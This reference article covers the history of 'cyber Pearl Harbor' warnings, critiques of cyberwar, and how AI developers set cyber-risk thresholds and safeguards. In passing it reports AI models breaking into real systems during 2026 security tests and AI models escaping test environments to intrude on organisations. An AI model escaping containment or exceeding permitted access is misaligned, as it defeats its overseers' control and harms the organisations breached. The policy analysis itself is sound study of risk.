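# "Cyber Pearl Harbor" warnings, their critics, and AI cyber risk thresholds

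## Background: attacks on infrastructure and AI safety thresholds

Companies that build advanced AI publish short lists of dangers that would lead them to restrict a model or stop work on it. Most of these lists include severe cyberattacks, usually beside biological weapons. Since 1991, American officials and experts have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise computer attack on critical infrastructure that would cause destruction and deaths and paralyse a nation. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on daily, such as power, water, transport, hospitals and banking. Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, made the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" famous in a 2012 speech. Nobody has carried out such an attack in the thirty-five years since the first warnings, which raises the question of why AI developers plan for one.

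In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, one of its upcoming models, had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI acted on test results and expert assessments, without requiring an attack to happen first.

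### How an intrusion works

Software contains flaws that let outsiders make a program do things its makers never intended. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw. When the makers learn of the flaw, they write a correction, called a patch, and the exploit stops working on a machine once its owner installs the patch. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists.

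Zero-days are valuable for that reason, but many intruders don't use them. They exploit old, unpatched flaws or log in with leaked passwords. In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real-world systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that most of them got in by similarly basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

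A cyber attack continues after the intruder gets in. The UK government white paper *Common Cyber Attacks* divides an attack into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a leaflet from Highland Council, a Scottish local authority, gives the same four. In an invented example, a gang wants to encrypt a hospital's records. The gang finds staff names on the hospital's website (survey) and emails one employee a malicious attachment (delivery). The attachment exploits an unpatched flaw in the word processor and gives the gang control of one laptop (breach). One laptop rarely holds much, so the gang searches it for an administrator's password, uses the password to log in to a server, and moves from machine to machine until it reaches the records. Security specialists call this lateral movement. Only then can the gang encrypt the files (affect).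 Highland Council warns that an intruder with full access is much harder to detect and remove.

Specialists call the whole sequence a kill chain, because a defender who breaks any link stops the attack. A model that writes excellent exploits but cannot find its way through a large network removes only one of an attacker's obstacles. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by the leading AI developers, therefore advises companies to map the chain and look for the steps that hold attackers up most. Help with those steps would change what an attacker can achieve.

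### Office networks and industrial control systems

The hospital gang attacked an office network, whose computers store and process information. Industrial control systems are computers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. They are one kind of operational technology. The American standards agency NIST distinguishes information technology, which manages data, from operational technology, which controls the physical world. Its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) is the standard manual on protecting operational technology. A fault in information technology usually delays business, while a fault in operational technology can wreck machinery, pollute a river or kill someone.

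That difference makes control systems awkward to defend. An office worker can restart a faulty computer, but restarting a controller may halt a process that has to run continuously, so operators schedule outages days or weeks ahead. They must also test every patch before installing it. Control equipment commonly lasts ten to fifteen years, compared with three to five for office computers, and some of it runs operating systems that the vendor no longer supports. Many of these devices lack encryption or even password protection. Isolation and specialised hardware once kept them safe, but companies have since connected them to their business networks for convenience and remote access.

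According to NIST, an intruder could cut off the operators' view of the plant, change commands or alarm settings, feed operators false readings so that they take the wrong action, or interfere with the safety systems meant to prevent injury.

The same peculiarities also hinder attackers. Many control systems use proprietary protocols, and NIST notes that predicting the physical effects of a change often takes experts in both the control equipment and the process it runs. An attacker who wants a particular physical result needs much the same knowledge. A well-run plant also separates the two kinds of network with firewalls and uses different passwords for each. Hackers reported to be "inside the power company" may therefore be reading its email, and would still need to take several difficult steps to control a circuit breaker.

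### What attackers do once they are in

People use "cyberattack" for very different acts, and much confusion about catastrophe comes from adding them together.

- Espionage: the intruder copies secrets and tries to leave no trace.
- Theft: the intruder takes money or data that will fetch a price. Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian broadcaster's account of a *Financial Times* analysis.
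- Ransomware: the attacker scrambles the victim's files and demands payment for the key.
- Wiper attacks: malicious software destroys data to make computers unusable, and there is no key to buy. NotPetya, which spread round the world from Ukraine in 2017, is the usual example.
- Physical sabotage: the attacker uses a control system to damage equipment or to stop a physical process.

The early stages of all five can look identical, so a defender who discovers an intruder may not know which one is under way. A foreign government's hackers hiding in a water company's network could be spying or preparing sabotage.

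Ordinary hacking is common. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. That figure includes incidents of any kind, however small, but excludes those that firms never noticed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes in *Who Pays?* that ransomware victims face disruption, legal fees and recovery work whether or not they pay the ransom.

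The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which pools forecasters' predictions, asked whether a state would use AI to significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The crowd's final estimate was 4%, and no such attack occurred. The question covered only states and only a few months, so the result is weak evidence about the years ahead.

### Frontier models, thresholds and uplift

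A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Current ones learn from very large amounts of text and code, and they can write a program, run it, read the result and try again with little human help. This makes them good at finding flaws in software. The skill is dual-use because it can help engineers patch flaws and criminals exploit them.

The offence–defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September 2026 that AI favours attackers for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. Martin, who reported the argument, added that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

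Developers handle the danger through published policies that many of them call frontier AI frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine of them used capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that defines thresholds for catastrophic risk.

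OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of the procedure. The company begins with a threat model, an account of how somebody could use AI to cause a disaster. It then identifies an ability that would make the disaster more likely, tests its models for that ability, and compares the results with the level it has set. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For the next level, Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

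Many of the cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that its models' score on these exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. The company decided to plan as though each new model could reach High. Its safeguards include training models to refuse requests that would clearly enable abuse, monitoring for malicious use, and offering the strongest abilities to vetted defenders first.

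A model crosses a threshold because of what it can do, regardless of how likely an attack is. OpenAI considers likelihood at the next step, when it judges how probable a disaster remains with its safeguards in place. Developers could in principle set thresholds on risk itself, meaning the probability and size of the harm, but the Frontier Model Forum judges such thresholds hard to apply reliably because the estimates are so uncertain. Ability is easier to measure, but developers need a threat model to connect a test score to a disaster, and a poor threat model can link a precise test to an implausible catastrophe.

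OpenAI sets a very high threshold for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The data breach at the credit firm Equifax was one of the costliest on record, and the short-term costs, legal settlements and security improvements that CSIS lists for it total at least $1.8 billion. OpenAI's monetary threshold is more than a hundred times that.

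Uplift is what a person can do with an AI model beyond what they could do without it. If a student can find a working attack tool with a search engine in an afternoon, a model that supplies the same tool gives the student almost no uplift, even if the conversation looks alarming. Uplift also depends on the user, since a novice may gain a great deal from advice that a professional already knows. Most company thresholds concern help for people with limited skill, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that this leaves out the expert, well-funded groups who may be able to do the most damage. The companies also have not agreed on how much uplift counts as "significant", a word that several thresholds depend on.

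### Three explanations for the cyber thresholds

One explanation is that the companies copied an exaggerated scenario. Sean Lawson, who studies what he calls cyber-doom rhetoric, makes this case in *The Day After 2* (Lawson 2026). AI firms had been rehearsing for "the day after" a major attack and briefing members of Congress about it. Lawson sees this as a script that American cyber policy has followed for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only disaster or the fear of it will make Washington act. He objects that the people who tell the story benefit from the response, and that journalists then treat the existence of the exercise as evidence of the threat, though he does not object to planning itself.

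The London think tank Chatham House had already argued in *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) that none of the predictions of systemic collapse had come true and that such talk draws attention away from ransomware and espionage. Lawson's argument about motive is weaker than this argument from failed predictions, because someone who stands to gain from a warning can still be right.

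The opposite explanation is that the thresholds describe a real danger that governments neglected. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* opens with an imagined 2030 in which power, banks, phones and air travel fail together, and argues that AI makes this plausible. On this view, thirty-five years without such an attack offer little reassurance, because large attacks used to require scarce experts and AI may make their skills widely available. For *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security, who all expected constant and highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months. The hedge fund Bridgewater told clients that it was managing money assuming a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year.

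These are the opinions of well-placed people, some of whom sell AI or protection against it. The two journalists acknowledge that organisations trying to secure their own systems seem to have caused most of that month's conspicuous outages. An economically destabilising attack is also much less severe than a cyber Pearl Harbor.

The companies may also have identified the right danger for mistaken reasons. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined one disaster in detail in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* It estimated that a cyberattack on the American grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. The main obstacle it found was coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds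 of targets. GovAI concluded that attacks causing $10 billion in damage look markedly easier and may make better thresholds.

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, takes a similar position in the analysis that Antena 3 reported. He thinks the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. He is also among the specialists who complain that AI leaders' catastrophe scenarios distract from the attacks that criminals and states already carry out with AI.

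The record of past attacks can help separate these explanations. If the companies copied an exaggeration, whatever has kept attackers from paralysing a country since 1991 should still hold them back once hacking is easy. That could be equipment that is hard to damage remotely, engineers who restore service quickly, or governments with nothing to gain. If the danger is real and neglected, attackers should have been held back by a lack of skilled labour, which AI models can supply. If GovAI and Lee are right, losses from theft, extortion and local outages should grow, but almost no one should be able to paralyse a country except a few states that have their own reasons not to.

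## The "cyber Pearl Harbor" scenario and its five premises

Past attacks can be evidence against a prediction only if the prediction is specific. Many cyber Pearl Harbor warnings are vague about who would attack, what would break and how far the damage would reach. Panetta's 2012 speech is the most useful statement of the scenario because it covers all three. By then the phrase was 21 years old, and experts had been disputing it since the 1990s.

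### Warnings before 2012

Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. The Journal of Information Warfare's short biography, *Winn Schwartau*, credits him with coining the phrase. In June 1991, 6.7 million telephone lines in Washington failed for several hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the failure to a mistake in the telephone switching protocol and uses the case to show how hard it is to tell an attack from an accident.

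In the mid-1990s the phrase spread among people who worked on computer security for the government. Ronald Gove of Science Applications International, a defence contractor, used it in 1995. According to a collection of early internet predictions at Elon University, he thought that a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience were enough to do great damage. In June 1996 John Deutch, the director of the CIA, warned of "electronic Pearl Harbor" attacks on vital information systems, and the deputy attorney general, Jamie Gorelick, addressed a Senate subcommittee the next month. Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* calls Deutch's remark the earliest public use, but Gove and Schwartau had used the phrase earlier.

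These speakers had little evidence about actual attackers. *Security in Cyberspace* (1996), a statement by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, blamed the intelligence agencies for not collecting data and businesses for not reporting break-ins. The staff concluded that nobody could reliably assess the threat, but they called what they knew of it "extremely disturbing" because of the range of things that attackers could do with the technology.

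Officials also used exercises. In the mid-1990s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the US military, ran *The Day After... in Cyberspace*, in which officials and executives advised a president through an imagined foreign crisis that included computer attacks on the United States. In 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran Eligible Receiver 97, in which hackers from the National Security Agency played a hostile state. They broke into real military networks with freely available tools but only simulated attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines. The exercise was good evidence that outsiders could get into American military computers, but it did not test whether they could black out a city.

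Expert testimony had the same gap. In 1998 members of L0pht, a group of hackers, told a Senate committee that a small skilled team with enough resources could shut down communications and utilities. The computer scientist Peter Neumann agreed that massive coordinated attacks were possible, and thought it might take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to make people pay attention. One participant in a later hearing that June recalled their testimony in a statement printed in the U.S. Senate's *S. Hrg. 105-614*, and warned that the country could not wait for "such an electronic Pearl Harbor". George Smith replied that autumn, in Issues in Science and Technology's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, that the menacing scenarios had never happened.

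By 2003 the idea seemed to be losing its hold. Government Executive's *Computer security officials discount chances of 'digital Pearl Harbor'* (2003) reported that three specialists on a panel agreed on this. One of them, Jim Lewis, had first seen the phrase in 1995. He counted more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since then, carried out with other weapons, while cyberterrorism had produced no comparable headlines.

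The phrase returned as military hacking units grew. Panetta used it in February 2011, when he was CIA director. In March 2012 General Keith Alexander, head of the new US Cyber Command, put "Preventing a Pearl Harbor Environment" in the title of a strategic assessment.

### Panetta's speech of 11 October 2012

Panetta (2012) gave the speech *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* to a business group aboard an aircraft carrier museum in New York. He said hackers who steal money and secrets were a real threat, but that there was a greater danger than crime. He warned that states or violent extremists could carry out a computer attack as destructive as 9/11.

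Panetta offered three kinds of evidence. First, attackers had recently flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic, slowing or interrupting service to customers. Second, two months before he spoke, a wiper called Shamoon had infected the Saudi state oil company Aramco. It replaced important files with an image of a burning American flag and overwrote the rest of the data, forcing the company to replace more than 30,000 computers. A similar attack hit the Qatari energy company RasGas days later. Panetta called Shamoon probably the most destructive attack on private business up to then. Third, he said foreign hackers were probing the control systems of American chemical, electricity and water plants and transport systems, and that some had got in.

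Shamoon, the most vivid of these examples, destroyed computers and data, but Panetta did not claim that it had damaged a well or a refinery or hurt anybody. The break-ins to control systems came much closer to the disaster he described, yet he gave no names, dates or places for them. He may have had good reasons to keep those details secret, but his audience had to take his word that the break-ins had happened.

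He then described how attackers could derail passenger trains or trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities, or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. In the worst scenarios, they would launch several such attacks at once "in combination with a physical attack on our country", and might also disable military systems and communications. He called the combined result a cyber Pearl Harbor.

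Panetta's worst case combines cyberattacks with a conventional attack on the country, which would cause some of the deaths and much of the fear. Most later uses of "cyber Pearl Harbor" describe a nation paralysed by hacking alone.

Panetta asked Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, a stalled bipartisan bill, so that companies could share information about threats with the government. He also wanted the government and business to develop basic security standards for power plants, water treatment works and gas pipelines, because too few companies had invested in even basic protection. "This is a pre-9/11 moment," he said, recalling that the country had not been ready in 2001 despite the warning signs. The Senate blocked the bill again that November, and President Obama issued an executive order on infrastructure security in February 2013.

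Panetta could have been right about the bill even if he was wrong about a cyber Pearl Harbor, because shared warnings and minimum standards would also have helped against thieves and spies, whom he had just described as the smaller problem.

He also combined two very different events. At Pearl Harbor, a government with a navy began a war that it intended to win. On 9/11, a terrorist group with no territory to defend killed civilians. Evidence that China could carry out a cyberattack is no evidence that al-Qaeda could, and there is little reason to infer a government's willingness to kill civilians from a terrorist group's. Panetta also told potential aggressors that the Pentagon had become much better at tracing attacks, which should worry a government more than a group that would claim credit anyway.

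### The five premises

The scenario holds only if five separate claims are true. The division into five is this reference's own, but each claim appears in Panetta's speech.

| Premise | What has to be true | Panetta's words |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Attackers can get into the computers that run infrastructure. | Intruders "successfully gained access to these control systems" |
| Physical damage | They can use that access to wreck equipment and kill people. | They could "derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals" |
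| Scale | They can do this in many places together. | "several attacks on our critical infrastructure at one time" |
| Motive | Somebody who is able to do it would choose to. | "An aggressor nation or extremist group could use these kinds of cyber tools" |
| Paralysis | The damage would stop the country from functioning. | "it would paralyze and shock the nation" |

Panetta supported some of these claims better than others. He presented access as a known fact. On motive, he said the government knew that intruders were seeking tools to cause panic, destruction and even deaths, though he did not say which intruders. For physical damage and scale, he had no past case to cite and spoke of what attackers "could" do. He asserted paralysis without support.

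Separating the premises also shows how a person can find each one believable and still doubt the whole scenario. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80% chance of being true when the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is about 33% (0.8⁵). If each has a 50% chance, the total falls to about 3%. This is easy to miss in a vivid story, because each added detail makes the events easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told.

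The calculation can understate the risk if the premises tend to hold together. A government that had decided to cripple the United States would spend years gaining access, studying equipment and preparing many targets, so a firm motive would raise the odds of access, damage and scale. An attack could also do serious harm without meeting every premise. If hackers derailed one chlorine train in a city, they might kill hundreds of people without achieving the scale or paralysis the scenario assumes.

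### How people used the phrase from 1991 to 2016

Panetta's version of the scenario is typical enough to test. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced the phrase through the American debate from 1991 to just before Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. Using content and rhetorical analysis, they found that its meaning had stayed largely stable and centred on catastrophic physical effects from attacks on critical infrastructure. *Unpacking cyberterrorism discourse*, an academic article on how the media present the threat, quotes a similar definition involving simultaneous attacks on telecommunications, city power grids or air traffic control.

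Government officials did most to spread the idea, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically. Speakers were often unclear about who would carry out the attack and often lacked supporting evidence. Without a named attacker, it was hard to judge whether anyone had a motive. It also meant that no particular enemy's inaction could disprove the warnings, which explains why they could persist so long without an attack.

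Lawson and Middleton also argued that the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" did harm by drawing attention to attacks on infrastructure, when the Russian hackers of 2016 instead stole emails and influenced an election. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), they quoted Lewis, who had compared the American focus on infrastructure to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. This is the weaker half of their case. By their own account, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress months before the Russian operation that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat, so the phrase cannot have misled everyone who mattered. Showing that it caused the failure in 2016 would take evidence about budgets and decisions, not only speeches and news reports.

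They conceded that securing infrastructure is a real concern, and they attributed the continued warnings partly to that concern and partly to the appeal of fear. Other scholars, such as Betz and Stevens in *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (2013), call the Pearl Harbor comparison threat inflation, meaning that it exaggerates the danger or its urgency beyond what the evidence supports.

### The case for comparing it with 1941

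The most careful defenders of the comparison point out that, contrary to popular history, the raid on 7 December 1941 followed years of worsening relations, sanctions and failed talks. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Preparing for a Digital Pearl Harbor*, American war games had even predicted the weekday, timing and direction of an attack on Oahu. The fleet was still unprepared. War on the Rocks' *Preparing for Inevitable Cyber Surprise* concludes that defenders who expect an attack can still misjudge who will strike, when, where, how and how badly. On this reading, thirty years of cyber warnings do not in themselves provide protection.

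James Wirtz, a political scientist who studies surprise attack, developed the comparison into a theory in *Cyber Analogies* (Goldman and Arquilla, 2014), a collection sponsored by US Cyber Command. In his scenario, a weak state wants something the United States would fight to keep it from getting. The weak state knows it would lose a long war, so it looks for a way to keep the American military out of the fight briefly. American forces depend on computer networks to find targets, coordinate units and deliver supplies. If an attack disabled those networks for long enough, the weak state could use ordinary troops to seize what it wanted. Washington would then have to accept the loss or start a costly war to reverse it.

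The stronger side tends to miss the danger because its analysts see that the enemy could not win a war, so they dismiss signs of an attack as irrational. Japan's planners understood the odds too. They told their political leaders that a successful raid would give Japan about six months of freedom in the Pacific, and hoped for a settlement within that time.

Wirtz also explains why warnings may not help. Commanders in Hawaii responded to warnings by guarding against sabotage, which left the base more exposed to bombers. Signs of a computer attack might appear only days or seconds ahead, too late to weigh the options. He proposes making an attack look unlikely to succeed. The military would build spare systems that function without the main network, practise fighting with its computers degraded, and keep changing its systems so that an enemy would not have years to study them. He concedes that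 this would be expensive and that nobody could say how much was enough.

This argument offers what Panetta's speech most lacked, a plausible reason for a government to attack, but it explains a different kind of attack. Wirtz's attackers target military networks, cause temporary and local effects, and kill as few people as possible. They need to keep deaths low because an American public that had lost thousands of people would demand the war they hoped to avoid. A government following this logic would have good reason not to poison the water of major cities. Wirtz's theory therefore supports the scenario's premises about access and motive but contradicts its premise of mass death. He acknowledges that no country had yet carried out the attack he described.

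Emily Goldman, John Surdu and Michael Warner also defend the analogy, in a chapter written from the attacker's point of view. Goldman was an adviser at Cyber Command and Warner its historian, so they were hardly neutral about the importance of cyberattacks. In their introduction to the collection, Goldman and Arquilla conclude that a thinking enemy would probably combine computer attacks with physical ones, and would grow more interested in them as a way to disable military power. Perkovich and Levite's later collection, *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), includes a chapter titled "Why a Digital Pearl Harbor Makes Sense . . . and Is Possible". In the same book, Robert Schmidle, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, and two co-authors write that no cyber capability had ever killed anyone. Perkovich and Levite advise readers to study where an analogy fails as closely as where it fits.

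The Pearl Harbor analogy fails first on paralysis, because the 1941 raid had nearly the opposite effect. It killed 2,403 people and wrecked much of the Pacific Fleet, but the United States declared war the next day, and its factories, railways and power stations kept running. The country fought for nearly four years and won.

The raid also opened a war. Japan struck to put the American fleet out of action while it conquered territory, and its troops were already moving. Panetta's mention of a physical attack keeps part of this, but most versions of the scenario have no invasion or other follow-up. Gartzke (2013), in *The Myth of Cyberwar*, allowed that the metaphor might be apt if foreign hackers could disable a powerful nation's defences and idle its factories. Lawson (2015) called it tasteless to use the memory of real disasters to promote fear of hypothetical ones.

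### The warnings of 2026

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Banks, insurers and security vendors also signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). The signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. They believed that defenders had a "limited window" to use the same AI to repair weaknesses that had built up for years. They asked every organisation to treat security as urgently as an attack in progress, and asked governments to pay to defend essential services that could not afford it.

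The letter contains no figures and cites no studies, but its signatories had recent experience to draw on. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reported that AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into several organisations. Many of the signatories also sell the tools that they want everyone to adopt. Their prediction is much more modest than Panetta's, since they did not claim that large numbers of people would die or that a country would stop working. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) described a swarm of threats to infrastructure as hacking becomes cheaper, and many thefts and ransomware attacks would be enough to prove the signatories right.

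On 9 October, Axios reported on AI companies' "day after" exercises, which Lawson criticised as an old script. RAND used the same name thirty years earlier. Players begin with an attack that has already succeeded. They can find out who would have to call whom and which decisions nobody has the authority to make, but not how likely the attack is.

The interviewees in VandeHei and Allen's 22 November report went further than the letter. They expected cyber disruption to become something people live with daily in 2027, like the weather. Even their best case included regular outages and occasional days without bank access or air travel. They thought a short-staffed government could not secure so many old systems in time. Most of the top AI and government leaders among them expected at least small attacks and feared much larger ones.

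Supporters of faster AI development and its fiercest critics agreed on this forecast although they want opposite policies, which counts in its favour. But the two journalists were relaying what officials say in private, and readers cannot examine the basis they describe, which is private intelligence and an understanding of what AI can do. Fifty people who read the same briefings may also hold far fewer than fifty independent opinions. One of the few named speakers, Horacio Rozanski, runs Booz Allen, a large government contractor that sells cyber defence. He called the month's disruptions the "fog *before* the war", although most of them appear to have been self-inflicted.

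Bridgewater's figure of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year is the only probability among these warnings. The fund has money at stake, which gives it a reason to be careful, but an investor's working assumption is different from a forecast. Insuring against a ruinous crash can be sensible at one in ten if the insurance is cheap, and a fund that prepares for one in three loses little if the true figure is lower. A week-long failure of a major payment system might also destabilise an economy without damaging machines or killing anyone, so even if the figure is right, it is almost no help in judging the chances of derailed trains and poisoned water.

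## Cyberwar: whether such an attack is war and who would gain from it

The warnings of 2026 mostly concern what attackers will soon be able to do, and much less why a government or group would want to paralyse a country. Political scientists have argued about that since around 2012, usually under the heading of "cyberwar". Their debate mixes a dispute over what counts as war with one over who would gain from a large computer attack. The second dispute matters more for judging whether anyone has a motive to attack, but people still cite the definition of war as if it showed that the danger is imaginary.

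### Rid's definition of war

In 2012 Thomas Rid, a scholar of war at King's College London, published *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. He drew three conditions for war from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who defined war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do our will.

- Lethal: the act kills people, or at least could.
- Instrumental: the attacker uses force, or the threat of it, as a means of making the enemy give way.
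- Political: the act serves a larger political purpose, and it becomes known at some point which side was responsible.

An act of war has to be violent, a means to an end, and political. Armed bank robbers may kill, and they use force as a means to an end, but they want money rather than a political result, so their robbery is not an act of war.

Rid then compared known computer attacks with the conditions. In 2007, during a dispute between Estonia and Russia, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic, which disrupted services but threatened nobody's life. Stuxnet, a malicious program that the United States and Israel apparently built, had an obvious political purpose. But it damaged only machines, centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and its makers kept quiet about it. Rid concluded that no computer attack had met all three conditions and that none was likely to. He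 thought so-called cyberwar consisted of new forms of sabotage, espionage and subversion (undermining a government's authority). States and rebels have practised all three for centuries, in peace as well as in war.

### Whether war has to kill

Stone (2013), in *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, disputed the condition that an act of war must be aimed at killing people. Clausewitz wrote of physical force, and Stone argued that force can do violence to things as well as to people. His example was Schweinfurt, the Bavarian town where Germany made almost all its ball bearings. American bombers raided it twice in 1943, killing 203 people on the ground in one raid and 276 in the other. The planners wanted to wreck the factories, and the deaths were incidental. Stone argued that if only attacks aimed at killing people count as war, the raids were sabotage, and so is much of Western warfare since.

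Stone needs a stronger example than the Schweinfurt raids. Rid requires only that an act of war be potentially lethal, and the raids killed 479 people. A better test would be a raid on an empty factory by aircraft that could not have hurt anyone, but such raids are rare.

Stone also had to explain how typing could be an act of force. He compared it to stabbing someone with a stiletto, a thin dagger that needs only a gentle push because its point concentrates the pressure. Poison gas also turns a small act into a large injury. On this view, a hacker at a keyboard uses a little force, and technology multiplies the violence. Stone rejected the idea that someone must eventually admit to an act of war, since a government could pursue hidden goals through secret attacks. Despite his title, he claimed only that cyberwar was possible.

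Rid replied in *More Attacks, Less Violence* (2013) that computer code cannot hurt a human body directly. It can act only on a machine and "does not come with its own explosive charge", so an attacker who wants destruction must use energy the target already contains. Rid called such destruction "parasitic on a target". Stuxnet, for instance, damaged centrifuges that were already spinning by changing their speed.

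He added that hacking tends to make sabotage less violent. Some American trade unionists of the early twentieth century wanted to stop machines during a strike without destroying them, but it was hard to halt a machine without breaking something. Hackers can often disable the software and leave the hardware intact. They can also do it from far away, without a crowd at the factory gate that might start a riot.

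Rid's reply explains why most hacking is bloodless, but it does not show that the harm from an attack must be small. Computers in industrial societies control a great deal of energy and poison, in chlorine tanks, dams, gas pipelines and moving trains. The attack Panetta described, derailing a train loaded with lethal chemicals, is parasitic in exactly Rid's sense, because the train supplies the speed and the poison.

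The definition does have practical consequences. After NotPetya, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who refused to pay, citing the policies' exclusion of hostile or warlike acts. New Jersey courts ruled in Merck's favour, and the parties settled in 2024. But a computer attack can be a disaster without being a war. If unidentified hackers poisoned a city's water and killed 5,000 people without making a demand, the attack would not meet Rid's conditions for war, but it would easily meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

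### What an aggressor would gain

Gartzke's separate argument does not depend on the definition of war. He granted that hackers might shut down power grids or close airports, but asked what they would have gained once service was restored. In his view, writers on cyberwar treat what is possible as if it were likely. A driver waiting at a crossing could kill a pedestrian by tapping the accelerator, but people walk in front of stopped cars every day because almost no driver has a reason to do it.

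Governments use force either to take what they want or to hurt an opponent until it gives way. Gartzke thought computer attacks were poorly suited to both. They rarely take anything, because most of the damage is temporary and engineers can repair it fairly quickly. A temporary failure helps an attacker who has troops ready to exploit it, much as a First World War artillery barrage helped only if infantry followed. Otherwise, the victim recovers, repairs the weakness and is angry at the attacker.

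Gartzke illustrated this with the 1941 raid on Pearl Harbor. If Japan's bombs had only disabled American ships for hours, days or perhaps weeks, Japan would have started a war with the United States without gaining the time it needed to seize the oilfields of Southeast Asia and fortify the western Pacific. He thought Japan's leaders would almost certainly have preferred not to attack.

By this reasoning, a computer attack on the United States on its own would gain the attacker little and bring retaliation, because no foreign army can conquer the country. Gartzke concluded, against the prevailing view, that hacking mostly favours strong states over weak ones, since strong states have the forces to exploit a brief advantage. His clearest example was Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia, when computer attacks accompanied the ground war.

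Gartzke's argument assumes quick repairs, an engineering claim he did little to prove. If hackers destroyed large transformers that take a year or more to replace, the damage could outlast a short war. The argument also applies mainly to isolated attacks, whereas Panetta and Wirtz both described cyberattacks combined with conventional force. Gartzke allowed for this, ruling out a cyber Pearl Harbor "except possibly" when a foreign power has decided that it can face American conventional forces on equal terms. The most obvious example would be a confrontation with China over Taiwan.

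### Threats and the limits of hacking

An aggressor might hope to win concessions by threatening a cyberattack without carrying it out, but a government threatened with a blackout has reason to suspect a bluff. To prove otherwise, the attacker must reveal something about its access, and the defenders can then fix the vulnerability. Gartzke called cyber weapons "use and lose" capabilities and contrasted them with stealth aircraft. When the United States revealed in the 1990s that it had aircraft that could evade radar, other countries could not quickly do much about it, so the threat remained effective. Anonymity is also a problem for attackers, because a victim cannot give in to someone it cannot identify.

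In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan listed four requirements for successful coercion: a clearly communicated threat, harm that the victim would find worse than giving in, credibility, and reassurance that the harm will stop if the victim complies. Reassurance is especially hard for a hacker to give, because the victim cannot easily check that the hacker has left. Borghard and Lonergan concluded that computer attacks have limited power to coerce on their own and more when a state combines them with its other means of pressure.

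Borghard and Lonergan also compared six strategies of coercion. Wearing down an opponent's resources, stopping its forces from working and cutting off its leaders looked feasible, but intimidating or punishing the population, and gradually raising the risk to it, did not. This suggests that blacking out cities is unlikely to win a dispute. But they warned that governments frustrated by these obstacles might reconsider the norms against attacking civilian infrastructure.

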